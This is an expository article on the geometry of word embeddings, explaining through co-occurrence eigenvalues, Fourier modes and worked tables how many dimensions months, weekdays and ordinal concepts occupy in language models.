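# How many embedding dimensions a cyclic or ordinal concept receives

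## What it means for a concept to occupy several dimensions

Language models and other neural networks represent each word as a list of numbers called its *embedding*. We can treat an embedding as a point in a space with one dimension for each number, often thousands in total. Related words tend to form regular patterns in this space, and the standard example is the twelve months of the year. Viewed in the right two dimensions, the months form a circle in calendar order, with December next to January. In a third dimension, the circle bends up and down into a saddle, like a Pringles crisp, and further dimensions add finer ripples. Researchers have given different accounts of how many dimensions such a concept takes up and why.

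The length of the lists is the model's *width*, written d. In Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, d is 2,304. Nobody can plot that many dimensions, so researchers look at *principal components*. The first principal component of a set of points is the direction along which they spread most, the second is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to it, and so on. If the points form a cigar shape, the first component runs along its length. The month circle plots the first two components. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reported such circles for months and weekdays in two language models. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) then obtained the month circle from much simpler models that learn only which words appear near each other.

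The word "dimension" has two meanings here. *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (Jazayeri and Ostojic, 2021) separates them for recordings of brain activity, and the same distinction applies to the embeddings of a concept. The *intrinsic dimension* of a shape is the smallest number of continuous variables that fix a position on it. A loop has an intrinsic dimension of one, whether it is flat or warped, because a single angle locates every point on it. The paper uses *embedding dimension* for the number of straight directions into which the shape extends, which is two for a flat ring and three or more for a warped one. In mice, for instance, the activity patterns of the neurons that track head direction form a twisted ring that extends into many more dimensions than one. Machine-learning researchers use "embedding dimension"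 for the width, so *subspace dimension* is a safer name for the number of independent directions that the embeddings of one concept occupy, up to a stated tolerance.

Even "intrinsic dimension one" is an idealisation for words. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved a language model's internal state smoothly around the weekday circle and found that its behaviour changed in steps, with one plateau for each of the seven days. Times of day, uncertainty and ordinary text did not fill the gaps between them. The weekdays are then seven separate points arranged in a ring rather than a continuous circle. Their subspace dimension is the same in either case, because it depends only on where the seven points are.

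### Waves around the year

Twelve points span at most eleven dimensions after their average is subtracted, just as two points span a line and three span a plane. A flat circle uses two dimensions, so the twelve months can form a loop that occupies anywhere from two to eleven. Waves around the year give a natural way to divide up that range.

A *Fourier mode* is a sine or cosine pattern over the items. One such pattern peaks in January and bottoms out in July, and its partner peaks in April and bottoms out in October. Plotting one against the other places the months on a circle. A pattern with twice the frequency peaks in January and July and dips in April and October. Plotting this pattern as height above the circle gives the saddle, which is how Karkada and colleagues explain the crisp. Its partner, shifted by a month and a half, needs a fourth dimension, so a three-dimensional plot cannot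 show it. Frequencies one to five each have a pair of patterns, which span a plane. Frequency six, which flips sign from each month to the next, has only one pattern. The five pairs and the single pattern give the months at most eleven dimensions. The seven weekdays have three pairs and so at most six dimensions, and comparisons between months and weekdays have to account for this difference.

A model could get such waves from *co-occurrence*, the frequency with which two words appear near each other in text. Karkada and colleagues use a normalised co-occurrence matrix, M\*, with a row and a column for every word. Each entry is the observed frequency of a pair minus the frequency expected by chance, divided by the average of the two. The entry is 0.67 for a pair that appears twice as often as expected by chance, and zero for a pair that appears exactly as often as expected.

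An *eigenvector* of such a table is a pattern over the words that multiplication by the table only rescales, and the scale factor is its *eigenvalue*. For example, an invented table for the four seasons might have 1 for a season with itself, 0 with its neighbours and −1 with the opposite season. Multiplying this table by the pattern "winter +1, summer −1, the others 0" doubles the pattern, so its eigenvalue is 2. The spring–autumn pattern also has eigenvalue 2, and the alternating pattern (+1, −1, +1, −1) has eigenvalue 0. Embeddings built from the patterns with non-zero eigenvalues would put the seasons on a circle in two dimensions. If the entries were instead −0.2 for neighbours and −0.6 for opposites, the first two eigenvalues would drop to 1.6, the alternating pattern's would rise to 0.8, and the seasons would need a third dimension. This extra dimension comes from a change in how strongly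 the text associates the seasons, since their cyclic order is the same in both tables.

### Three measures of the same twelve points

Besides the subspace dimension, two other measures describe how a concept fills its space. The *mode count* is the number of distinct frequencies, which is one for a flat circle and two for a circle with a saddle. The *variance share* is the fraction of the points' total spread that lies in a given mode or set of modes. In a flat circle, the once-a-year mode has all of it. Four constructed arrangements of the months show that the measures do not always change together.

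| Arrangement of the twelve months | Subspace dimension (exact) | Dimensions for 95% of the spread | Mode count | Variance share of the once-a-year mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat circle of radius 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 100% |
| The same circle, with alternate months raised and lowered by 0.4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 86% |
| The same circle, plus a twice-a-year circle of radius 0.4 and a three-times-a-year circle of radius 0.2 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 83% |
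| Twelve perpendicular vectors of equal length, average subtracted | 11 | 11 | 6 | 18% |

The main circle holds nearly the same share of the variance in the zigzag crown (second row) as in the rippled loop (third row), yet one shape spans twice as many dimensions as the other. The number of dimensions depends on the tolerance as much as on the shape. Jazayeri and Ostojic mention 80 per cent of the variance as a common threshold, and at that threshold the first three rows all have dimension two.

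The embeddings of real months extend beyond the two dimensions shown in circle plots. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) computes month embeddings from 17 million words of Wikipedia by taking the eigenvectors of the months' own table, without training a network. The two once-a-year patterns, which form the circle, have eigenvalues of 2.17 and 1.59, and the two twice-a-year patterns have eigenvalues of 0.88 and 0.76. Spread along a component is proportional to its eigenvalue, so the circle's two components hold at most 70 per cent of the total spread, and less if components after the fourth are counted. The months therefore need at least three dimensions to meet even the lenient 80 per cent threshold.

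The symmetry is only approximate. In a perfect cycle, the two eigenvalues of a pair would be equal, but here they are 2.17 and 1.59. The eigenvectors are not pure waves either. Between 86 and 99 per cent of each one belongs to its nominal frequency, and the rest belongs to other frequencies. Almost any real data contains traces of every frequency, so a mode count also needs a threshold for which ones to include.

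### Concepts with two ends

The months are a *cyclic concept*. An *ordinal concept*, such as historical years or the number of characters so far in a line of text, has two ends. In principle it could fit on a straight line, which takes one dimension, while a loop needs at least two. In practice ordinal concepts curve as well. Their strongest pattern runs from low at one end to high at the other, the next rises and falls once, and together they trace an open horseshoe. Because the ends don't join, the waves don't have to repeat after a full turn, so their frequencies need not be whole numbers. The patterns also come singly, so an ordinal concept can gain dimensions one at a time, whereas a cyclic one mostly gains them in pairs.

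*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) gives a well-studied example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. To predict where a line of fixed-width text should break, the model tracks how many characters the line already has. The researchers averaged its internal state for each count from 1 to 150, and six principal components captured 95 per cent of the variance among the 150 averages. The count is a single variable, but it is represented on a curve that twists through six dimensions. A linear readout still recovers the count very well (R² of 0.985), so a good linear readout does not mean that the points lie on a line.

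The number of dimensions also differs between models for nominally the same concept. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) compared three models and found that the row number in a table took three or four components in two Gemma models but only one in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B. Numeric magnitude took four or five in all three.

### What might set the number

Karkada and colleagues attribute the number of dimensions a concept receives to the statistics of text. In their account, word embeddings of width d encode the d strongest eigenmodes (eigenvectors with their eigenvalues) of the whole vocabulary's co-occurrence table, each scaled by a simple function of its eigenvalue. A concept then receives as many dimensions as it has eigenmodes above a *cut-off*, the eigenvalue below which the embedding has no dimensions left. The researchers suggest that the geometry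 inside larger models is also largely independent of task and architecture. Their proofs cover only the simple embedding models, and their evidence for larger ones is that the measured shapes look similar.

A rival account gives more weight to width and to competition from other features. Eleven dimensions are a small fraction of a model's 2,304, so width can matter to the months only because thousands of other features also need space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress and rebuild twelve features with cyclic correlations. They varied the size of the compressed layer but kept the correlations the same. Without a nonlinearity, the networks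 kept the strongest principal components, as the eigenvalue account predicts. With a ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero, they formed a circle only when the layer had fewer than six dimensions. From six to ten dimensions, they put features in opposite pairs, and at twelve, they gave each feature its own direction, perpendicular to all the others.

The eigenvalue account also involves competition, so the two accounts conflict less than they first appear to. A weak mode of the months has to compete with the modes of every other concept in the vocabulary for a dimension. The accounts differ on whether a network with limited dimensions adds modes in order of strength or rearranges everything.

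The remaining possible explanation for the extra dimensions is how the concept is used. Jazayeri and Ostojic propose that intrinsic dimension reflects what information a population of neurons carries, and that the larger, spanned dimension reflects how the brain processes it. More dimensions make it easier to read out one variable without disturbing another, but they make generalisation somewhat worse. Gurnee and colleagues argue similarly that giving each of 150 character counts its own perpendicular direction would be wasteful, while a single line would not keep neighbouring counts distinct enough for the model to act on. The model instead uses a rippled curve, which takes up more dimensions than a line but far fewer than 150.

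*Context Is King* (2026) provides some of the most direct evidence that the number of dimensions depends on how a model uses a concept. It used prompts to make two language models treat the weekdays as a cycle or as a line, then measured the participation ratio, an effective number of dimensions that gives less weight to directions with little spread. In Gemma-31B, the ratio was 4.0 for the cycle and 1.5 for the line; in Qwen-27B, it was 3.8 and 2.7. Training text and width were the same in both conditions, so neither can explain the drop. A defender of the eigenvalue account could fairly reply that the theory is about the embeddings of the words themselves, while these measurements come from the last token before the model's answer, where the state reflects the current task.

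Doubling the width while keeping the training text fixed would help distinguish between the accounts. If eigenvalues set the count, the strong modes of the months should keep their proportions, and the only change should be that weaker modes, previously below the cut-off, are added in order of strength. A model already wide enough to hold every eigenmode of the table should not change. If nonlinear packing sets the count, the whole arrangement can change. Prieto and colleagues' networks went from opposite pairs at six dimensions to perpendicular features at twelve, and in a perpendicular arrangement the once-a-year mode has no more of the spread than any other pair. If the count depends on what the model does with the months, doubling the width should have little effect as long as those uses stay the same, while a new task at the old width should change the count. This last prediction about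 width is the loosest, because Gurnee and colleagues' trade-off includes a penalty for using more dimensions, and a wider model might have room for more ripples.

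## Theory: the dimension count implied by co-occurrence eigenvalues

The eigenvalue account begins with word2vec, a 2013 algorithm that learns embeddings from pairs of words. Some are real pairs, meaning two words that appear near each other in a text, and others are random. Each pair's score is the dot product of its two embeddings (the sum of the products of matching coordinates). Training raises the scores of real pairs and lowers the scores of random ones.

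For any two words i and j, let P(i, j) be the frequency of the pair among real pairs, and P(i)P(j) its frequency if words were drawn independently. If the pair's score is x, it contributes this much to the training loss:

P(i, j) · log(1 + e^(−x)) + P(i)P(j) · log(1 + e^x)

The first term raises x and the second lowers it. They balance when e^x equals P(i, j) divided by P(i)P(j), so the best score is the logarithm of that ratio, the *pointwise mutual information* (PMI) of the pair. PMI is zero for a pair that appears as often as expected by chance and 0.69 for a pair that appears twice as often. Levy and Goldberg published this result in 2014, and *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) describes it as the foundational link between word2vec's geometry and a co-occurrence table. Storan and colleagues call the table a "shifted" PMI matrix because weighting random pairs more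 heavily than real ones subtracts a constant from every score.

Word2vec thus *factorises* the PMI table, meaning it looks for embeddings whose dot products reproduce the table's entries. An exact match needs a width d at least as large as the table's *rank*, the number of its non-zero eigenvalues. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) point out in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* that practical models never have that much width. Their own had 200 dimensions for 10,000 words. Levy and Goldberg's result identifies the target but not which 200-dimensional approximation the model learns, and the number of dimensions left for the months depends on that approximation.

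Embeddings built from the approximation to PMI with the smallest total squared error scored 8.4 per cent on a standard test of analogies (man is to woman as king is to what?), while word2vec scored 68.0 per cent. They do badly because PMI falls without limit as a pair of words becomes rarer, so pairs that almost never occur together dominate the squared error.

### From word2vec to the strongest eigenmodes

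In the 2025 paper, Karkada and colleagues simplified the loss first and solved the problem afterwards. For small scores, log(1 + e^(−x)) is close to log 2 − x/2 + x²/8, and log(1 + e^x) is close to log 2 + x/2 + x²/8. With these substitutions, the loss for each pair becomes a parabola in x. Its lowest point is the pair's entry in the normalised co-occurrence matrix:

M\*(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)]

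Near zero, M\* is almost the same as PMI (for a pair that co-occurs at twice the chance rate, M\* is 0.67 and PMI is 0.69). Far from zero the two differ widely, because M\* stays between −2 and 2, which prevents rare pairs from dominating as they can with PMI.

The parabolas still differ in steepness because common pairs contribute more to the loss. The researchers chose weights that make them all equally steep. They also gave each word a single embedding, whereas word2vec has one for the word itself and another for its appearances as a neighbour. Apart from constants, the loss is then the sum of (wᵢ · wⱼ − M\*(i, j))² over all pairs, where wᵢ is the embedding of word i.

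The Eckart–Young theorem gives the best solution. A symmetric table is the sum of its eigenmodes, and leaving some of them out costs a squared error equal to the sum of their squared eigenvalues. A model with room for d modes therefore does best to keep the d largest, provided they are positive. If λₘ is the m-th largest eigenvalue and φₘ(i) is the value of its eigenvector at word i, the m-th coordinate of that word's embedding is

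√λₘ · φₘ(i)

The square root is needed because a dot product multiplies the coordinates of two embeddings, which gives the full λₘ. It also makes the variance along each component proportional to its eigenvalue. Rotating all the embeddings together leaves every dot product unchanged, so the theory determines their shape but not their orientation.

These simplifications reduce accuracy only slightly. On two billion words of Wikipedia, the simplified model scored 65.1 per cent on the analogy test, and direct factorisation of M\* scored 66.3 per cent. The first three components of both word2vec and the simplified model corresponded to biography, government and geography.

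During training, the model also learns the modes one after another until it runs out of width. From a very small random start, each mode grows along an S-shaped curve, taking a time roughly inversely proportional to its eigenvalue. This order depends on how the loss weights different pairs. In a related model of next-word prediction, *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* describes a weighting under which all the modes grow at the same time. Karkada and colleagues have no formula for the result under arbitrary weights, so the theory is exact for a close relative of word2vec and approximate for word2vec itself.

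A model with one embedding per word can't represent modes with negative eigenvalues, because the dot product of a vector with itself is never negative. Karkada and colleagues (2026) found that the positive and negative parts of Wikipedia's M\* have about the same rank, so such a model can't represent roughly half of the modes. A model with separate neighbour embeddings can, by flipping the sign of a coordinate in one of its two lists, so it keeps the modes whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value. The same text can therefore give a concept a different set of dimensions in the two models.

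### Why a cycle produces waves

In the 2026 paper, Karkada and colleagues move from the whole vocabulary to the twelve months by assuming that the embedding width is at least the rank of M\* and, for simplicity, that no eigenvalue is negative. Every dot product between embeddings then equals the corresponding entry of M\*, so the geometry of the months depends only on the twelve-by-twelve block for pairs of months. They describe this part of their analysis as covering embeddings with as many dimensions as words, or 25,000 for their Wikipedia vocabulary. Embeddings used in practice are far narrower relative to their vocabulary. Gemma 2 2B, for example, has 2,304 dimensions for a vocabulary of 256,000.

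They also assume *translation symmetry*, meaning that the co-occurrence of two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year. The kernel C(r) gives the co-occurrence strength for months r steps apart. Each row of the block is then a copy of the row above, shifted by one place, which makes the block a *circulant* matrix.

Circulant matrices have waves as their eigenvectors, and a short calculation explains why. Take a cosine wave that goes round the year n times. Multiplying the block by this pattern replaces each month's value with a weighted sum over all twelve months. The months r steps before and r steps after have the same weight, C(r), and their two values add up to 2cos(30° · n · r) times the value at the month in the middle. The whole sum is therefore the original wave multiplied by a number:

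λₙ = C(0) + 2C(1)cos(30°n) + 2C(2)cos(60°n) + … + 2C(5)cos(150°n) + C(6)cos(180°n)

This number is the eigenvalue. A sine wave of the same frequency gives the same eigenvalue, so the eigenvalues come in equal pairs. At frequency six, the sine wave is zero in every month, so that frequency has no pair.

Proposition 1 in the paper turns these eigenvalues into embeddings. For L evenly spaced items on a loop, with item i at angle θᵢ, the coordinates after subtracting the average are

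√(2/L) · [√λ₁ cos θᵢ, √λ₁ sin θᵢ, √λ₂ cos 2θᵢ, √λ₂ sin 2θᵢ, …]

The months go around one circle once a year, a second circle at right angles to it twice a year, and so on. These circles follow from symmetry, and their radii depend on the kernel, which comes from the text. An unpaired alternating mode has the prefactor √(1/L) instead. Subtracting the average removes the constant mode without changing the others.

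The proposition also covers grids in two or more dimensions whose edges wrap around. It doesn't cover unevenly spaced items such as the 48 contiguous US states, so Karkada and colleagues had to find the eigenvectors for the states numerically. The strongest ones were again slow variations across the map.

### The twelve months worked through

Corollary 2 applies Proposition 1 to a kernel that falls exponentially with distance, as e^(−distance/σ). The parameter σ is the distance over which the strength drops to 37 per cent. Positions run from −1 to 1, so the year has length 2 and one month is 1/6. The kernel also adds up the contributions from every turn of the loop, because a mention of April may go with the previous January or the next one. When the loop has very many items, the eigenvalue for frequency n is

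λₙ = 2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)

At high frequencies this falls in proportion to 1/n². For exactly twelve items, the paper's formula becomes, apart from a constant factor that cancels when we take shares,

λₙ = sinh(a) / (cosh(a) − cos(2πn/12)), with a = 1/(6σ)

where sinh(a) and cosh(a) are half the difference and half the sum of e^a and e^(−a).

Suppose σ is 1, so that the association decays over half a year. The kernel is then 1.31 for a month with itself, 1.16 for neighbouring months and 0.85 for months half a year apart. As entries in M\*, the values for neighbours and opposites would correspond to pairs that appear about 3.8 and 2.5 times as often as chance predicts. With a = 1/6, the formula gives these eigenvalues:

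| Times round the year | Patterns | Eigenvalue of each | Variance share | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.132 | 60.7% | 60.7% in 2 dimensions |
| 2 | 2 | 0.326 | 17.5% | 78.2% in 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.165 | 8.9% | 87.1% in 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.111 | 5.9% | 93.0% in 8 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.089 | 4.8% | 97.8% in 10 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.083 | 2.2% | 100% in 11 |

The eleven eigenvalues add up to 3.73, so the first pair's share is 2 × 1.132 / 3.73. A matrix's eigenvalues add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, so we can check the 3.73 against the block. Including the constant pattern's eigenvalue of 12.03 brings the total to 15.76, which matches twelve diagonal entries of 1.313.

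In this example, five dimensions are enough for 80 per cent of the variance, seven for 90 per cent and nine for 95 per cent. Each of these counts stops halfway through a pair. The two patterns in a pair have equal eigenvalues, so there is no theoretical reason to include one without the other. Rounding up to whole pairs gives six, eight and ten dimensions.

The number of items also matters. With the same kernel but 365 calendar dates, the first six dimensions hold 82 per cent of the variance instead of 87, because hundreds of weak high-frequency patterns account for the rest.

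### Smoother kernels need fewer dimensions

The decay distance affects these shares less than one might expect. If σ is 0.2, so that the association decays in little more than a month, the once-a-year pair accounts for 39 per cent of the variance. Its share rises to 61 per cent when σ is 1, but cannot exceed 63 per cent however large σ becomes. This limit exists because an exponential kernel has a sharp corner at distance zero, however slowly it decays, and reproducing a corner requires high-frequency waves.

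A bell-shaped kernel has no corner at zero distance, so its variance is concentrated in fewer dimensions than that of an exponential kernel. With a standard deviation of three months, the pair of dimensions that cycles once a year holds 97.6 per cent of the bell-shaped kernel's variance, and four dimensions hold more than 99.9 per cent. For an exponential kernel that decays over the same three months, four dimensions hold only 75 per cent. On a loop with many items, the bell-shaped kernel's eigenvalues shrink like e^(−cn²), for some constant c, while the exponential kernel's shrink only like 1/n². The kernel's shape near zero can therefore affect the dimension count more than its overall breadth does.

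Karkada and colleagues model how the kernel arises. Many words appear more often at certain times of year, such as "ski" in winter and "beach" in summer. Suppose each word has a seasonal profile of the same shape, centred on its own time of year, and that words occur independently once the date is known. The co-occurrence of two words then depends on how much their profiles overlap, and the strength of each frequency in the kernel is the square of its strength in the profile. If the twice-a-year component is half as strong as the annual component in the profile, it is a quarter as strong in the kernel. Broad, gentle seasonal profiles therefore give a smooth kernel and few substantial dimensions.

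The paper's seasonal model assumes a smooth kernel with rapidly falling eigenvalues, while the exponential formula that the researchers fit to Wikipedia has a corner and a long tail of eigenvalues. Both models put the once-a-year circle first, but they can differ widely in how many dimensions follow it.

A related problem is that the exponential formula fits the month table well except on the diagonal, where each month is paired with itself. Karkada and colleagues argue that this mismatch does not change the order of the modes, because adding a constant to the diagonal adds the same constant to every eigenvalue. But it does change the variance shares. In the worked example, lowering the diagonal from 1.31 to 1.23 raises the share of the first six dimensions from 87 to 97 per cent, while raising it to 1.39 lowers their share to 81 per cent. A count based on a variance threshold therefore depends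 on how often a month's name is repeated nearby, which has little to do with the order of the calendar.

### Unpaired waves on a line

On a line, the ends break the symmetry. If the years in a sample run from 1700 to 2020, 1700 has neighbours on only one side. The co-occurrence of two years may still depend only on the time between them, but the rows of the table no longer wrap around, so Proposition 1 doesn't apply.

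Proposition 3 solves this case for the exponential kernel, in the limit of many evenly spaced items on a line from −1 to 1. The proof relies on a special property of that kernel, which turns the search for eigenvectors into an equation like the one for a vibrating string. The solutions are alternating sines and cosines, sin(k₁x), cos(k₂x), sin(k₃x) and so on, with the average subtracted from each cosine. Their eigenvalues have the same form as on a loop:

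λₙ = 2σ / (1 + σ²kₙ²)

The ends of the line determine the values of k. Sine patterns must satisfy tan k = −σk, and cosine patterns must satisfy tan k = k/(1 + σ(1 + σ)k²). For σ = 1, the first four solutions are 2.03, 3.29, 4.91 and 6.36. These correspond to 0.65, 1.05, 1.56 and 2.02 complete waves along the line, so the frequencies are not whole numbers.

On a line, all the eigenvalues are different. Eigenvalues on a loop come in pairs because shifting a wave by a quarter of its length gives another wave that fits equally well. On a line, the shifted wave no longer meets the conditions at the ends, so dimensions come one at a time. With σ = 1, the first four hold 45, 20, 9 and 6 per cent of the variance, just under 80 per cent in total. A loop with very many items and the same σ has 75 per cent in its first two pairs.

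Unlike the months, historical years have no fixed range, so a researcher must choose one. Since σ is relative to the length of the line, it changes with that choice. If the range becomes four times as long while the text statistics stay the same, σ falls from 1 to 0.25, and the share of the first four dimensions drops from 80 to 60 per cent. The dimension of historical years therefore depends on which years the researcher includes, even in one model with one tolerance.

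### Symmetry delivers dimensions in blocks

The pairs on a loop are one case of a general rule, which Storan and colleagues derive from group theory, the mathematics of symmetry. A *group* here is a set of moves that rearrange the items without changing the co-occurrence table. One such move shifts every month forward by one. It turns the once-a-year cosine into a mixture of the cosine and sine of the same frequency. Repeating the move never produces a pattern outside the plane of those two waves, and no smaller space of real-valued patterns within that plane is closed in this way.

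Such a minimal closed set corresponds to an *irreducible representation* of the group. A symmetry move can't change a pattern's eigenvalue, so all the patterns in the set have the same one. The embedding therefore gains them all at once as the cut-off falls. On a cycle, these sets are the pairs of waves and, when the number of items is even, the single alternating pattern.

On a sphere the blocks are larger. If items lie at points on a sphere and their co-occurrence depends only on the angle between them, the patterns are *spherical harmonics*, the equivalent of sines and cosines on a circle. Each has a degree l, a whole number that corresponds to frequency, and there are 2l + 1 patterns of each degree. Degree one has three patterns, which are the x, y and z coordinates, degree two has five, and degree three has seven. If the symmetry is exact and the eigenvalues fall with degree, the total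 goes from 3 to 8 to 15, with no values in between. Storan and colleagues tested this on the positions of stars and constellations. Their theorem assumes that the items cover the sphere evenly, which stars do only roughly.

The 24 major and minor triads (three-note chords) in music are another example. Their symmetries are transposition, which moves every chord up by the same interval, and inversion, which exchanges major and minor. The theory splits the 24 patterns into ten planes and four single patterns. One of the single patterns is constant, so subtracting the average removes it. In each plane, the twelve major chords form a circle and the twelve minor chords form another, interleaved with it.

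Symmetry determines the size of each block, but the kernel determines how the blocks rank. For months, slow waves come first because co-occurrence declines steadily with distance in the calendar. In 371 chorales by Bach, chords a fifth apart occur together more readily than chords a semitone apart, so a higher frequency has the largest eigenvalue. The strongest plane contained the circle of fifths, in which neighbouring chords are seven semitones apart. This is a wave of frequency five when chords are ordered by semitone.

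Real text is only roughly symmetric, so a cut-off can fall between the eigenvalues of a block and leave a concept with only some of that block's dimensions. An odd number of dimensions for the months therefore does not by itself refute the theory.

### Every mode is present at full width

At the unlimited width the propositions assume, the exact number of dimensions carries almost no information about the text. In the exponential example, every eigenvalue is positive for any σ, because cosh(a) is always greater than the cosine subtracted from it. Every concept then fills all the dimensions its items can span, which is 320 for the 321 years from 1700 to 2020. The count would fall only if some eigenvalues were exactly zero, which measured frequencies almost never produce.

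To get a smaller number, we need a cut-off. In the worked example, a cut-off of 0.2 leaves four dimensions, 0.1 leaves eight, and 0.05 leaves all eleven. The eigenvalue formula doesn't determine which cut-off to use.

A limited width imposes a cut-off on the eigenmodes of the whole vocabulary, which need not match the months' own waves. Each vocabulary mode assigns some value to every month, so eleven modes with unrelated values would be enough to spread the months over all eleven dimensions, even if most of the spread were tiny. To say that a concept receives one dimension for each of its own modes above the cut-off, we have to assume that the vocabulary's modes separate by concept.

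Karkada and colleagues construct a model in which the seasonal modes separate cleanly from the others. Each word has a time of year and several yes-or-no attributes, such as gender, which affect co-occurrence independently. Apart from the constant pattern, every mode with a non-zero eigenvalue is then either a pure seasonal wave or a pure attribute. Modes separate less cleanly in real vocabularies, so counting the months' dimensions requires a tolerance for the small contributions of other modes, even after the embedding width has fixed a cut-off.

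## Theory: what sets the cut-off between modes kept and modes lost

At width d, the cut-off is the d-th largest eigenvalue of the whole vocabulary's table. No dimensions are reserved for the months, so their twice-a-year pattern competes with their once-a-year pattern, with the biography, government and geography patterns that rank first on Wikipedia, and with thousands of patterns that have no obvious meaning.

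### Month rows of a vocabulary-wide table

The eigenvalues calculated so far for the months come from the months' 12-by-12 block of M\*. But the cut-off applies to the eigenvalues of the full table, which is 25,000 by 25,000 in the 2026 paper by Karkada and colleagues.

At a limited width, the month embeddings are the twelve month rows of the full table's d strongest eigenvectors, with each column multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. The principal components of these rows give the shape. The dot product of months i and j is

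λ₁φ₁(i)φ₁(j) + λ₂φ₂(i)φ₂(j) + … + λ_dφ_d(i)φ_d(j)

When no eigenvalue is negative, this sum approaches M\*(i, j) as d grows. At smaller widths, a different set of d modes could approximate the month block better, because the model minimises its error over all 625 million entries, and only 144 of them pair a month with a month. It can fit the months badly if that frees a dimension to reduce the error for more words.

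A pattern can therefore be strong in the block and weak in the full table. Suppose writers often repeat a month's name soon after using it, for reasons unconnected with the season. The repetition raises the block's diagonal, and so all twelve of its eigenvalues, but it affects only twelve entries of the full table. An embedding of moderate width has too few dimensions to represent it. The sharp corner in the exponential kernel, which gives the months their long tail of weak dimensions, could disappear in the same way if it is specific to month names. The months would then form a smoother curve at limited width than their own block suggests.

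### Eigenvalues that grow with the number of seasonal words

Some month patterns are strong in the full table because many other words share them. The seasonal model of Karkada and colleagues shows how much this sharing matters. In it, a word i centred on time of year tᵢ has this probability at date t:

P(i) · [1 + g(t − tᵢ)]

where g is the seasonal profile, with an average of zero over the year. The co-occurrence of two words is then

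P(i, j) = P(i)P(j) · [1 + K̃(tᵢ − tⱼ)]

where K̃ measures the overlap between two profiles. The PMI of the pair is log(1 + K̃), which depends only on how far apart the two words are in the year. The table for all N seasonal words is then circulant, just as the month block was, and its eigenvectors are waves that run through "hurricane" and "December" alike.

Each eigenvalue of this table is a sum with one term for every seasonal word. If the number of seasonal words doubles and the profile stays the same, every seasonal eigenvalue doubles, but the entries of the month block do not change.

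The gaps between eigenvalues also grow with N, which makes the strong modes hard to disturb. A change to the 144 month-month entries has a fixed size. By Weyl's theorem, no eigenvalue can move by more than that size, and by the Davis–Kahan theorem, an eigenvector can turn only by an angle of roughly that size divided by the gap to the nearest other eigenvalue. The researchers tested the removal of every month-month co-occurrence, and the circle should survive even this if there are enough seasonal words. The argument holds for a fixed width as N grows without limit. Weak modes in a real vocabulary are less protected, because neighbouring eigenvalues can be very close together.

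Words differ in more than season. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) explains word analogies with a model in which co-occurrence depends on discrete attributes. Two words that agree on attribute r co-occur 1 + sᵣ times as often as they otherwise would, and two that disagree co-occur 1 − sᵣ times as often. Karkada and colleagues' combined model takes its yes-or-no attributes from this model.

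Theorem 5 of the 2026 paper combines the two models. The vocabulary has one word for every combination of N times of year and m attributes, so its size V is N · 2^m. Season and attributes multiply the co-occurrence rate independently, and the logarithm in PMI turns that product into a sum. Apart from the constant pattern, the non-zero eigenvalues are

- V · κₙ for each of the two seasonal waves of frequency n, where κₙ is the average over the year of log(1 + K̃) times the cosine of that frequency
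- V · βᵣ for attribute r, where βᵣ = ½ log[(1 + sᵣ)/(1 − sᵣ)]

Both formulas contain V, so we can divide by it and compare κₙ with βᵣ directly. The paper uses the theorem to show that the circle survives alongside the attributes. It does not rank the two kinds of mode at limited width, but the ranking follows from the Eckart–Young theorem, which applies to modes of any kind.

The theorem assumes that every word is seasonal, which overstates the seasonal eigenvalues. If only a fraction p of the words are seasonal, the same calculation gives seasonal eigenvalues of p · V · κₙ, while an attribute that affects every word keeps its full V · βᵣ. If seasonality varies in strength from word to word, each word contributes in proportion to the square of its seasonal swing, so a thousand mildly seasonal words can contribute less than a hundred strongly seasonal ones.

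### The ranking worked through

Suppose the seasonal pairs have scaled eigenvalues of 0.30, 0.08 and 0.04, and five attributes have 0.25, 0.15, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.05. These numbers are invented, but they describe moderate effects. Words from the same time of year co-occur about 2.1 times as often as chance predicts, and words half a year apart about 0.54 times as often. Words that agree on the strongest attribute co-occur 1.24 times as often as chance predicts, and words that disagree on it 0.76 times as often.

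| Width | Mode that the last dimension adds | Scaled eigenvalue | Dimensions for the season |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Once a year | 0.30 | 1 |
| 2 | Once a year, partner | 0.30 | 2 |
| 3 | First attribute | 0.25 | 2 |
| 4 | Second attribute | 0.15 | 2 |
| 5 | Third attribute | 0.10 | 2 |
| 6 | Twice a year | 0.08 | 3 |
| 7 | Twice a year, partner | 0.08 | 4 |
| 8 | Fourth attribute | 0.06 | 4 |
| 9 | Fifth attribute | 0.05 | 4 |
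| 10 | Three times a year | 0.04 | 5 |
| 11 | Three times a year, partner | 0.04 | 6 |

At width 4 the months form a circle in two dimensions. At width 7 they have four dimensions, and the circle accounts for 79 per cent of their variance. At width 11 they have six, and the circle accounts for 71 per cent. The months stay in two dimensions from width 2 to width 5, so an experiment that tried only those widths would wrongly suggest that width has no effect on how many dimensions they receive.

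These counts assume that all twelve months have the same attributes, so that subtracting the average removes the attribute coordinates. May breaks this assumption in English because "may" is also a verb. Its embedding can differ from the others in a direction unrelated to the calendar, which gives the months an extra dimension. Karkada and colleagues leave May out when they compute the principal components of the months in their word embeddings.

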